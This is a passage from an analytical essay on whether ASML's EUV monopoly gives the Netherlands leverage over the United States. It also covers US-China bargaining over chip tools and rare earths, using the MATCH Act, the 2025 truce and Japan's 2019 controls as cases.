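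1. ASML is the only company that can supply EUV scanners.
2. Chipmakers have no other way to make the chips AI needs.
3. The EU has the legal power to stop the exports.
4. The EU would accept what the ban costs Europe.

ASML's monopoly rests partly on American technology. Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, traces the monopoly to the 1990s, when Congress cut funding for EUV research and Intel took it over. ASML joined the American research effort in 1999, while tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. Two years later, ASML bought the leading American lithography company and became the only scanner maker with access to the American patents. It still builds EUV scanners under a licence from the US Department of Energy.

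The light source is also American. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds it in San Diego with the German laser maker Trumpf. Each source has more than 450,000 parts and fires a laser at droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, heating them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. Washington could stop ASML from making EUV scanners by withholding this component.

Withholding light sources would be an awkward reply to a Dutch ban, though, because it would prolong the shortage of EUV scanners that the ban had already caused for the chipmakers that supply American companies. To put pressure on The Hague, Washington would have to target the rest of ASML's business. ASML also runs its DUV light source business from the United States, and it sold 279 DUV machines in 2025 compared with 48 EUV machines, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026).

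#### Machines already in the fabs

Chipmakers have no good replacement for EUV. Canon has invested for years in nanoimprint, which presses the pattern onto the wafer with a stamp, but Dylan reports that nobody has made durable stamps with such tiny features.

A ban on new scanners would leave the old ones running. TSMC could keep making as many AI chips as it does now, and could make some more by moving other customers' products to older machines. To reduce output, the Netherlands would have to ban servicing too. The machines need a lot of maintenance, and engineers have to learn some of it from experience, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle that releases tin in the light source. But Dutch export law may not cover all of this work, because ASML's American subsidiary makes the light source and could send parts and engineers from San Diego.

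AI would also keep improving for a while without more chips, because better algorithms let developers do more with the hardware they have. The claim that AI progress would slow after a year or two is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it would halt.

#### Who can stop the exports

The Dutch government decides on each ASML export licence application, so it, rather than the EU, has the power to impose a ban. Other member states could only encourage a ban or object to it. Germany's authority over Zeiss gives it little extra power, because Zeiss delivers its EUV optics to ASML inside the EU, and export controls apply when goods leave the EU.

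To hurt American AI companies, the Dutch government would also have to ban sales to countries outside its dispute with Washington. The main buyers of EUV scanners are TSMC, Samsung and Intel, none of them European. A ban on shipments to the United States would hurt Intel but would not affect Nvidia's supply from Taiwan. The Netherlands would therefore have to stop sales to Taiwan, and probably South Korea too. Because ASML has so few customers at home, it would lose nearly all its EUV sales while the ban lasted.

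#### What a ban would cost each side

A rough calculation suggests that the ban would hurt the United States more than the Netherlands, at least before Washington responded. Selling 48 EUV scanners a year at about $200 million each brings in roughly $10 billion, or about 0.7 percent of Dutch GDP. Epoch AI forecasts 5.9 million Nvidia processors in 2026, which would be worth $236 billion at about $40,000 each. If a year's deliveries of new scanners would let TSMC make a fifth more of these processors, the ban would deprive Nvidia's customers of about $47 billion worth in the following year. The one-fifth is a guess, and counting sales overstates the loss on both sides, but the gap is wide enough that large errors would not reverse the result.

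Then comes the American response. Let R be what that response costs the Netherlands, and suppose it costs the United States nothing. Using the equal split from earlier, with L now the American loss and C the Dutch one, the concession is:

**x = (L − C − R)/2**

With L = $47 billion and C = $10 billion, the Netherlands could obtain a concession worth about $18 billion if R were zero. At R = $37 billion, just under 3 percent of Dutch GDP, it could obtain nothing, and above that it would have to make concessions itself. Washington could probably inflict that much through tariffs, restrictions on ASML and limits on access to the dollar system, without involving NATO. The weakest premise in the argument is therefore the last, that Europe would accept the cost.

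### What the talks of 2022 to 2024 showed

The best evidence on whether ASML gives the Netherlands leverage over Washington comes from the talks that produced the Dutch controls on immersion scanners. Dylan, a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials who took part in the talks and published the results as a preview of a longer paper. Few medium-sized countries will ever control anything as hard to replace as ASML, so if it didn't give the Dutch leverage, weaker chokepoints are unlikely to do better.

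In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the United States could not simply impose changes, "because the Americans need us too." In January 2023 President Biden raised immersion scanners with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House, and before the end of the month Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had concluded an unpublished deal.

The Netherlands restricted these machines, as Washington wanted. The interviews supported the view that, without American pressure, it would not have done so when it did. One former American official said the Dutch acted "because the United States was forcing them to". They had reason to refuse, since ASML's orders support suppliers across the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. The United States therefore had power over the Netherlands as Dahl defines it, which is the ability to get another actor to do something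 it would not otherwise do.

#### Signs of Dutch influence

The Dutch may still have won something, since the American controls of October 2022 look like a concession to them. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, said that allies kept asking the United States to have "skin in the game", and he called the controls "a down payment". The controls hurt American toolmakers, Lam Research most of all. They also addressed an old Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese fabs make up for the EUV scanners they couldn't buy.

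Dylan doubts that this was much of a concession, because Washington would not have imposed the controls unless it expected them to hold back Chinese chipmaking. That seems right. The security benefit D already offset much of what Washington gave up. The Dutch may have affected the timing, since one former official described the controls as a "bet" on getting Dutch agreement quickly.

The delays are better evidence. The Dutch government published its rules in June 2023, and in September it issued licences that let ASML keep shipping the newly controlled machines until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent China 21 DUV machines in October and 16 in November. If all 37 were immersion scanners at nearly $90 million each, they were worth up to $3.3 billion. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023.

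Even here the Dutch government deserves only part of the credit. According to Dylan, the Dutch and American governments had agreed the timetable for the controls in advance. The size of the shipments surprised both governments. In November 2023 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, met ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded him too. An American official recalled Wennink blaming the Dutch government. In January 2024, soon after the Americans noticed the gap that ASML had been using, the Dutch government closed it by revoking licences for two of the newer models.

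The American rule of October 2023 overrode Dutch law by covering older ASML scanners on the basis of their American content. It also let The Hague tell Beijing that it had no choice, which may have spared the Netherlands some Chinese retaliation. Even if the Netherlands benefited in this way, it is odd to count losing control of the decision as leverage.

#### Why Washington held back

The United States could have applied the foreign direct product rule to ASML's scanners from the start. One former official called the rule a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to use. Dylan therefore asked why the United States had waited, and no former American official named Dutch retaliation as a reason.

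The main reason was the Biden administration's commitment to alliances. Sullivan has said publicly that the administration preferred working with allies to coercing them. Some officials also worried that foreign toolmakers would redesign their machines without American parts, which would have weakened American controls in the long run. Several later thought they should have moved faster and pushed harder.

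This is strong evidence that a Dutch threat to withhold EUV scanners played no conscious part in American decisions, but weaker evidence that such a threat would fail. None of the interviews describes a Dutch official making one, so they can't show how Washington would have reacted. The worry about redesigned machines was also a worry about how ASML might respond, though that response would be slower and commercially motivated. And an administration that prizes "voluntary cooperation" with an ally may value it partly because the ally controls something important, even if nobody says so afterwards.

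Dylan's interviews support only limited conclusions. They cover one negotiation under one president, and Dylan spent a few weeks on the research and doesn't say how many people were interviewed. The tally includes any reason mentioned at least once in an interview, so a passing remark counts as much as the deciding factor. The officials were also recalling events from two to four years earlier, and by the time of the interviews they knew that the Netherlands had given way and that ASML had shipped more to China than they expected. That probably makes the case for pushing harder seem more obvious than it was in 2022. They may also prefer to remember their restraint as a matter of principle.

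#### Three conditions for leverage

From the case Dylan draws three conditions that a medium-sized power must meet:

- It controls something that the leading power cannot easily replace.
- Losing access would cost the leading power more than it costs the medium-sized power.
- The medium-sized power can withstand escalation, either in the same supply chain or in other areas, for as long as it matters.

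The Netherlands meets the first with EUV scanners and, on the rough figures above, probably meets the second, but it fails the third. One interviewee said it was hard to see the Dutch winning if each side kept retaliating. Another thought that using ASML against Washington would take more appetite for risk than the Dutch have shown.

Dylan explains the American advantage with the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the power to set the framework in which others act. American companies design most of the leading chips and the software for designing them, so almost any machine contains something under American jurisdiction. This helps explain why the third condition is hard to meet. It also suggests that the first two are worth less than European governments hope, because a country can have a near-perfect monopoly and still depend on its customer for parts.

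### Reasons to rate the Dutch position higher

The AI boom has made ASML more important than it was in 2023, and Dylan expects the company to become a key bottleneck for AI as demand for computing grows. American officials who dismissed the possibility of Dutch retaliation in 2023 might take it more seriously now.

A short suspension would also be much cheaper for ASML than a ban. ASML has no competitor in EUV, so a customer whose scanner arrives three months late still buys it. Delaying a quarter's deliveries, worth about €2.1 billion, by three months would cost ASML roughly €40 million in interest at 8 percent a year. If a year of deliveries adds a fifth to Nvidia's output, as assumed earlier, the same delay would reduce that output by about $3 billion worth of processors. Before retaliation, the Dutch advantage is therefore far greater for a brief pause than for a long ban, and the threat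 of a pause is more credible.

But a pause gives Washington the same reasons to respond. It might also do lasting damage, because it would give the United States a new reason to pay for a second EUV supplier, and TSMC and Samsung a new reason to help. Creating one would take many years, but the Dutch government would still be risking ASML's best business for whatever it gained in three months.

The Netherlands could avoid much of this by changing which customers get their machines first. In a shortage, ASML loses nothing if a scanner meant for Intel goes to TSMC instead. But American AI companies would lose little too, because TSMC makes their processors. Threats of this kind therefore do the United States little harm, and more harmful ones invite retaliation.

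Smaller uses of Dutch influence look more promising. The interviewees credited the Dutch with close coordination with ASML, the personal attention of Rutte and his national security adviser, and officials who knew the technology well enough to argue over details. The Dutch could use these strengths, without threatening anyone, to affect which models a rule covers, when it starts and whether existing contracts are exempt. Each of those can be worth hundreds of millions of euros to ASML.

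In 2022 and 2023, the Dutch benefited from President Biden's unwillingness to coerce allies. Their position has since become less comfortable in one respect, because a bill that Congress took up in 2026 would require the US government to use the coercion that Biden's officials had decided against.

### The MATCH Act as a test

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, with co-sponsors from both parties. It would require American officials to identify the most important chipmaking equipment and the Chinese fabs of most concern, then persuade allied governments to act. Allies would have to bar the listed equipment from all of China and refuse licences for anything going to the listed fabs and for servicing machines already in those fabs.

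| Days after enactment | What the April version requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Officials begin talks with allied governments |
| 60 | They give Congress a list of equipment and fabs |
| 90 | They report on the talks and on possible incentives |
| 150 | They certify that all allies have matched the controls, or extend American controls to those that have not |
| 240 | Final deadline, if they use a single 90-day waiver |

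The waiver is available only if allies are already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to adopt the controls and the secretaries of defence and energy agree to it. Once an ally has matched the controls, officials may lift the American controls on its exports. If the ally later weakens its rules, officials have 60 days to restore the American controls. The law would expire after five years.

The April version lets officials reach foreign machines either by claiming jurisdiction over the whole machine, as the foreign direct product rule already does for some equipment, or by restricting what foreign companies do with essential components that American law already covers. For ASML, the second route could mean an American order that no light source from Cymer in San Diego may go into a scanner bound for China. Such an order would be harder for ASML to defy than a fine, because ASML would have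 to replace Cymer.

#### Dutch and European opposition

Dutch ministers have lobbied against the bill for months. In June, cabinet members were in Washington about it for the second time in a short period (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In late November, the cabinet repeated that the Netherlands would not let others dictate to it (ANP, *Kabinet over Match Act*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, cut short a foreign trip to spend two more days lobbying in Washington in the second week of December (Darroch, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026).

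Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that European controls had no leaks. Ministers raised the bill with the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany has its own interest because two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, supply ASML. Zeiss warned that the measures would unfairly burden European companies.

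All of this is an attempt to persuade Washington. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, promised to do whatever it takes "to convince our American friends". That is not a threat to withhold ASML's scanners, and it fits what the interviewees said about the earlier talks.

The money at stake may also be too small to justify such a threat. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales were at risk but thought ASML could redirect most of that demand, ABC News reported. On the earlier estimates, a ban on immersion scanners would cost ASML about €4 billion a year in gross profit if it sold none of the machines elsewhere, and €0.8 billion if it sold four fifths of them. A year without EUV sales would cost it about €4.8 billion at the same margin. Carrying out the threat for a year would therefore cost ASML more than the law it was meant to prevent,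 perhaps six times as much.

The Dutch government has interests at stake beyond ASML's profits. Jetten objects mainly to Washington deciding Dutch export policy. If American officials could block the export of any scanner, the Netherlands would also lose most of what it could offer China. A government might accept large losses to avoid that, though it would lose less under a law that expires after five years than under a permanent one.

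#### Possible countermeasures

Brussels is preparing for a possible trade confrontation, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026). The EU's main legal tool would be the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that lets the bloc respond to economic pressure with trade restrictions.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument would be slow to use. Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* notes that a majority of member states must vote to recognise that coercion is taking place, so hesitant governments can stop the process before anyone discusses a response. Under the EU's usual voting rule, at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, would have to agree. The Netherlands and the five governments that backed it in November represent about 45 percent.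 The paper proposes letting the European Commission decide whether coercion is taking place, while governments keep control of the response.

Europe's threat might be stronger if it didn't rely mainly on ASML. Tariffs or limits on American technology companies would spread the cost across the EU, whereas an EUV ban would put most of it on one Dutch region. The EU could also order ASML to ignore the American rules, as European governments ordered companies supplying the Soviet gas pipeline to do in 1982. ASML would then have to break either European or American law. Since it depends on an American light source, it would probably obey Washington or try to quietly stop selling to China.

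The Netherlands could instead adopt the controls itself and ask for something in return. It made a similar choice in September 2024, when it tightened its own rules and so regained the licensing decisions on two older scanners. The Senate version of the MATCH Act leaves room for such a deal, describing a diplomatic agreement with incentives for allies as the "most sustainable path to alignment". The Centre for European Reform's *US-China tech rivalry* presents the new controls as both an opportunity and a risk for Europe.

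#### Where the bill stood on 9 December 2026

By July the bill's supporters had lined it up for inclusion in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). That improved its chances of becoming law, because Congress passes a defence bill every year and members rarely want to block it over one provision.

On the evening of 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which included the MATCH Act. That morning it had still looked as if the act might be delayed. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the proposal too broad and said Congress might not consider it until the next year.

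The new text is milder than the original, but Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The text also presses allies to stop servicing machines in Chinese fabs, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill on 9 December, and a House vote could follow that week. The Senate would then have to pass it and the president sign it.

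If he signs by the end of December and the April deadlines still apply, allies would have until about 30 May 2027 to match the controls, or until late August with the waiver.

The Dutch may have helped soften the bill. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* attributes an earlier round of cuts to pushback from allies and American technology companies. But Congress dropped the ban on cryogenic etching tools and kept the one on immersion scanners, the ban that the Netherlands most wanted removed, so American companies' objections seem to have counted for more.

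#### What each outcome would show

| Outcome | What it would suggest | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The bill passes and the Netherlands matches it for nothing | The United States has power over the Netherlands, as in 2023 | The Dutch government had come to share the security concern |
| The Netherlands matches it in return for exemptions or compensation | Dutch bargaining power worth roughly what it received | Washington would have offered the same terms anyway |
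| The Netherlands refuses and ASML obeys American law | ASML gives The Hague little power over Washington | ASML could resell the scanners, so obeying was cheap |
| The EU threatens countermeasures and Washington backs down | European bargaining power | Tariffs did the work and ASML hardly mattered |
| Congress drops or delays the provision | Very little without evidence of the reason | American companies objected, time ran out, or the White House wanted a deal with China |

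If the bill passes, the most likely of these outcomes seems to be a deal in which the Netherlands adopts most of the controls and wins some exemptions. This would resemble what happened in 2023. The exemptions would be the best available measure of Dutch bargaining power. For example, if the Netherlands kept the right to service scanners in Chinese fabs, it would have protected part of a business worth about €1.4 billion a year to ASML.

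The bill's failure in Congress would not necessarily be a Dutch victory. The bill gained momentum from a scandal over Nvidia and Chinese access to its chips, which has nothing to do with the Netherlands, and it could lose momentum for equally unrelated reasons. The strongest evidence of Dutch power would be American officials changing course and saying, then or in later interviews, that they feared losing EUV scanners. No American official said this about the earlier talks.

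## Retaliation, and what past controls have bought in negotiations

China can respond to a cut-off by withholding goods that the jurisdiction imposing it needs. That jurisdiction then has more to lose if the talks fail, so it can win less from them.

Let R be what the target's retaliation costs the imposer, and r what it costs the target itself. If the talks fail, the target now loses L + r and the imposer loses C + R. An equal split gives:

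**x = (L + r − C − R)/2**

With L = 100 and C = 20, the concession was 40. Retaliation that costs the imposer R = 50 and the target r = 10 lowers it to 20. The target's own cost helps the imposer, because a target that would hurt itself by retaliating has more reason to settle. If R rises to 90 and r stays at 10, the imposer gains no concession, and if R is any higher, the imposer would have to make a concession itself.

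The target also has to make its threat believable, since retaliating costs it r. China's record helps make its threats believable. CSDS (2025), a Brussels policy brief, finds that over three years China answered each new American technology control or tariff increase with measures aimed at the US defence industry. UI (2025), a brief from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, suggests that retaliating in 2025 may have given China more leverage than holding back would have.

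### What China can withhold

China's strongest position is in refining minerals. It is the dominant refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with about 70 percent of world capacity, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026). In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare earths. That October it announced licence requirements for the technology to mine, refine and recycle them, and for machines that make electric car batteries (Gehrke and Oertel, 2025, *Escalate to Negotiate*).

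In 2024 China also banned, in principle, sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). It suspended that ban in November 2025 but can let it take effect again. China can also withhold basic chips, investigate foreign companies, or stop buying foreign crops and aircraft.

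There is little evidence on how much toolmakers depend on these materials. CSIS warns that the Netherlands relies on critical Chinese imports for advanced manufacturing, but gives no figure. Scanners use magnets to move the wafer, so a shortage could in principle stop scanner production. But ASML sold only 327 lithography machines in 2025, and a stock of magnets for that many should cost little compared with the price of the machines. The greater danger is probably that a small supplier of motors or lasers keeps no stock.

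Most of R therefore falls on other industries. Carmakers need magnets for millions of vehicles, and the 2025 licensing delays forced some European companies to halt production. When deciding whether to license a scanner, the Dutch government would have to consider the effect on German car factories as well as on ASML.

C already includes part of the loss of access to the Chinese market, so counting the whole loss as retaliation would count that part twice. If the Netherlands bans exports of immersion scanners to China, China cannot retaliate by refusing to buy them, but it can still refuse to buy older scanners or Dutch goods unrelated to chips.

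The size of r is uncertain. Camba argues that a rare earth ban would hurt Chinese manufacturers because traders would hoard material and raise prices in China. His evidence is a 40 percent rise in one Chinese benchmark price in August 2025, after a disruption to shipments. An export ban would normally leave more material in China and push prices down, so a single price rise is weak support. CSDS points to a more convincing cost, which is that China would probably have to cut exports to almost all other countries to keep minerals from reaching the United States through them.

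### How soon the dependence could end

Camba expects new mines and refineries in Australia, Canada, Norway and elsewhere to weaken China's position considerably by the early 2030s, if they open at the planned capacity. Weakening its position in heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium will take longer, because they are hard to separate and almost all processing is in China. If China cut off supplies before then, American military stockpiles would keep some defence production going for several months. Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply for their electric and hybrid cars.

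He concludes that China's mineral leverage will run out while American chip leverage grows. The forecasts described earlier make this less certain. Low and colleagues expect China's own immersion scanners, capable of making 7-nanometre chips, to enter large-scale use between 2032 and 2038, so China's dependence on foreign chip technology and American dependence on Chinese minerals could ease within a few years of each other.

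After China's 2010 dispute with Japan, rare earth prices rose as much as tenfold by some estimates, and Japan found other suppliers, but China still dominated refining fifteen years later. Camba explains that cheap, reliable Chinese supply had removed the incentive to build alternatives. China's October 2025 rules would also slow new refineries by limiting exports of the equipment they need, much as the United States tries to slow Chinese toolmakers.

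Speed matters at least as much as duration. A magnet shortage can stop a car factory within months, while a ban on selling chip tools may take a year or two to reduce chip supply. Suppose the first-year losses in the first example are L = 5, C = 5, R = 40 and r = 5. Governments that looked only at that year would expect the imposer to concede 17.5, although over the whole period it should win 20. A president who wants a deal before an election may focus mostly on first-year losses.

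### Chip design software for rare earths

The clearest recent case of the United States trading away a technology control involved software. In May 2025 it restricted Chinese access to the programs engineers use to design chips. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply more than 70 percent of the Chinese market for these programs, according to a Reuters report carried by InnovationAus, *US lifts chip design software curbs on China*.

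Washington wanted Beijing to approve rare earth exports faster. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) explains that Washington believed the delays broke the spirit of a truce the two governments had reached in Geneva. Talks in London in June did not immediately end the US limits on EDA software. Late that month, China agreed to review export applications, and the United States agreed to cancel its corresponding measures. Synopsys (2025) received a letter imposing the restrictions on 29 May and another rescinding them on 2 July.

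A person familiar with the American discussions told Reuters that the United States had "escalated to de-escalate" and would return to where it had stood in February or March. By that account, the software limits did not leave the United States in a better position than before the dispute, though they may still have been valuable.

Suppose the United States would lose 40 from the rare earth limits and China would lose 10. With nothing to offer in return, the United States would have to concede 15 to have them lifted. Now add software limits that would make China lose 30 and the United States lose 5. The formula gives (30 + 10 − 5 − 40)/2, or −2.5, so the United States has to concede only 2.5. This is close to a deal in which both sides drop their measures and concede nothing more. The software limits reduce what the United States has to concede by 12.5, but they don't win it anything new.

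The software's share of that credit is impossible to determine because the United States had also restricted exports of ethane, jet engines for China's C919 airliner and equipment for nuclear power plants, and it had high tariffs in place.

### The affiliates rule and the truce

On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a company already on a US restricted list. DLA Piper's *US trade deal with China update* (2025) calls this the 50-percent ownership rule. The rule would have stopped many sales of chip tools to unlisted subsidiaries of Chinese groups. China announced its wider rare earth controls ten days later. President Trump then threatened a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods from November, according to the South China Morning Post.

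Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists what each side promised:

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year | Suspend the October rare earth controls; issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite |
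| Fentanyl | Cut the related tariff by 10 percentage points | Stop shipping certain chemicals to North America |
| Other tariffs | Keep higher tariffs suspended | Suspend retaliatory tariffs imposed since March 2025 |
| Shipping | Suspend measures against Chinese shipping for a year | Remove its countermeasures |
| Companies and trade | – | End investigations of American chip companies; buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year |

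*The rows group related promises. The two governments did not price them separately.*

Both sides could call the Affiliates Rule a success. Camba writes that Beijing got the United States to pause the rule by threatening US industry. But the United States could say that pausing it helped get rid of China's October controls. Since China announced those controls only after the rule took effect, the two measures largely cancel out.

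China's other promises went beyond restoring the position of early September, but tariffs are at least as likely to explain them as the rule about subsidiaries. The threatened 100 percent tariff would have affected far more Chinese companies than that rule. Washington traded a rule that was about a month old, and the American list includes none of the 2022 to 2024 controls on chipmaking machines, which Washington uses to deny China the equipment.

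China's promises delivered less than they first appeared to. The White House described the general licences as "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". Six months later, it announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that China would address American shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, as well as its own limits on selling rare earth processing equipment. The need for a second promise suggests that the first had not worked.

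By November 2026 rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 escalation, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report. China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for the year, but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said China had learned not to fulfil a promise all at once. This is sensible for a country that expects new American controls, and it means that anyone who measures American bargaining power by the text of a deal will overestimate it.

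### When the suspensions fell due

The one-year suspensions ended in November 2026, and both governments renewed them for about two months:

| Suspended measure | Due to return | Now due to return after |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rare earth controls | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's controls on exports to 16 American organisations | November 2026 | about 10 January 2027 |
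| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

*Dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security, AsiaOne and Xinhua.*

AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the rare earth extension as part of a broader suspension of Chinese trade countermeasures. Neither government announced a new concession in exchange for the extra two months. Ganglani's *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said in September that the truce would run until 10 January. Trump and Xi were expected to discuss a longer extension at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

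Trade can remain restricted after a control is suspended. Chinese companies still have to apply for a licence to sell dual-use goods to the 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). China has also kept its ban on dual-use exports to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Beijing, like Washington, seems to use some controls for bargaining and others to deny access to goods.

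The American rule on rented AI computing tested the truce when it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", but five days later it extended the gallium suspension. China may have held back because it feared losing the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, or because of the September agreement or the coming summit. It may still retaliate, since it has promised to respond to such controls.

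Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told Reuters that the United States had gained nothing strategically, while China had won some easing of the technology embargo. That is fair if one compares the outcome with American demands, but too harsh if the alternative was the full October controls, which would have required licences for a much wider range of goods.

### Nexperia and the cost of basic chips

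Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, is on the American Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule would have extended American restrictions to Nexperia. CSIS writes that the Dutch government took control of the company in autumn 2025 partly because of American pressure connected with the rule.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese packaging plant. Losing this one plant's exports disrupted car production around the world and shut down Honda plants in Mexico. The lack of a cheap chip can stop car production, just as the lack of a cheap tool can stop a fab.

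China wanted the Dutch intervention reversed. In the November 2025 deal, it promised Washington to let exports from Nexperia's Chinese facilities resume. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, after talks with Chinese officials, although a separate court ruling still kept Wingtech from running the company. China won this partial concession probably mainly because carmakers were short of chips.

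Throughout this dispute, the Netherlands controlled machines that China badly wanted. According to ECFR's *Beijing hold'em*, Europe gave few clear signals in 2025 that it would take counteraction, and the EU neither shaped the US-China deal nor took part in negotiating its extension. The case therefore shows that being able to threaten ASML's sales was not enough to deter China from retaliating, but it can't show how China would have responded if the threat had been made.

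### Answering rare earth limits with a DUV ban

Some Europeans want to use that threat. In October 2025 the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, suggested restricting DUV machines in response to Chinese rare earth limits (Tom's Hardware, *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban*). In March 2026 the EU Institute for Security Studies also called for an "escalate to de-escalate" strategy (Corlin 2026, Euronews). Neither the Dutch government nor the EU has tried such a ban.

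The reasoning resembles that behind the American use of software limits. If China is already withholding rare earths, Europe is already bearing much of R, and a scanner ban gives Europe something to trade for relief. ECFR also argues that China has less left to retaliate with where it has already imposed similar measures.

The software limits took effect almost at once, but a ban on new scanners would leave China's fabs running while European factories waited for magnets. A servicing ban would work faster, though perhaps still not fast enough.

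The ban's costs could also strain European unity. ECFR warns that export restrictions concentrate the damage in particular regions, while import restrictions spread it more widely. ASML and its suppliers would lose sales so that carmakers and wind turbine companies elsewhere could get materials. The Dutch government would normally have to approve the ban, although ECFR thinks the EU could use its Anti-Coercion Instrument to impose temporary licensing or quotas.

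The proposal could also fail because the Netherlands may not be able to promise China renewed access to the machines. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, points out that European governments tempted to loosen DUV controls would run into American extraterritorial rules, which the MATCH Act would extend.

ECFR reports that China asked the EU to drop tariffs on Chinese electric cars and controls on dual-use goods in return for easier access to rare earths. The Netherlands still requires licences for all immersion scanners, so China has not won the demand on dual-use controls. Even a painful shortage may not persuade a government to lift controls if it values denying China the equipment.

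Japan's experience gives little reason to hope that chip tools will deter China. In January 2026 Beijing imposed what ECFR calls a comprehensive ban on mineral and material exports to Japan because of the Japanese prime minister's comments on Taiwan, even though Japan makes nearly all the tracks that Chinese fabs use. Beijing may have judged that Tokyo would not risk its toolmakers' sales in China, or it may have cared enough about Taiwan to accept the risk of losing access to Japanese tools.

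### Japan's 2019 controls on South Korea

Japan had itself restricted chip materials during a political dispute seven years earlier. On 1 July 2019 it announced tighter controls, effective three days later, on three chemicals bound for South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, used to etch and clean wafers; photoresist, a light-sensitive coating; and fluorinated polyimide. Japanese exporters could still sell them, but needed a separate licence for each contract instead of one covering many shipments.

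Japan's trade ministry said it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of sensitive goods, so officially Japan was not asking for a political concession. News media mostly described the export restrictions as retaliation for a 2018 South Korean Supreme Court ruling that ordered Japanese companies to compensate victims of wartime forced labour. Japan maintained that a 1965 treaty had settled those claims.

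*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) estimates the effects by comparing trade in the restricted chemicals with trade that the controls did not affect. It also uses a "synthetic" comparison, a weighted mix of unaffected trade chosen to match the trend before the controls.

| Chemical | Japan's share of Korean imports, 2018 | Effect on Japanese exports to Korea | New suppliers found |
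|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | down 96.8% | United States, Taiwan |
| Photoresist | 88% | no large fall | Belgium |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | no large fall | – |

Exports did not collapse where Korea depended on Japan most. Makioka and Zhang suggest one reason in a column on an earlier version of the study, which put the fall in hydrogen fluoride exports at 87.9 percent. In December 2019 the Japanese ministry allowed three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales, so Japan never really tested the restriction that gave it the most leverage.

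The import shares may also understate Korea's dependence. Makioka and Zhang write that Japanese companies supplied more than 90 percent of Korean imports of two of the three materials, but their customs figures do not show shares that high, probably because customs categories combine the very pure chemicals that fabs need with ordinary industrial grades.

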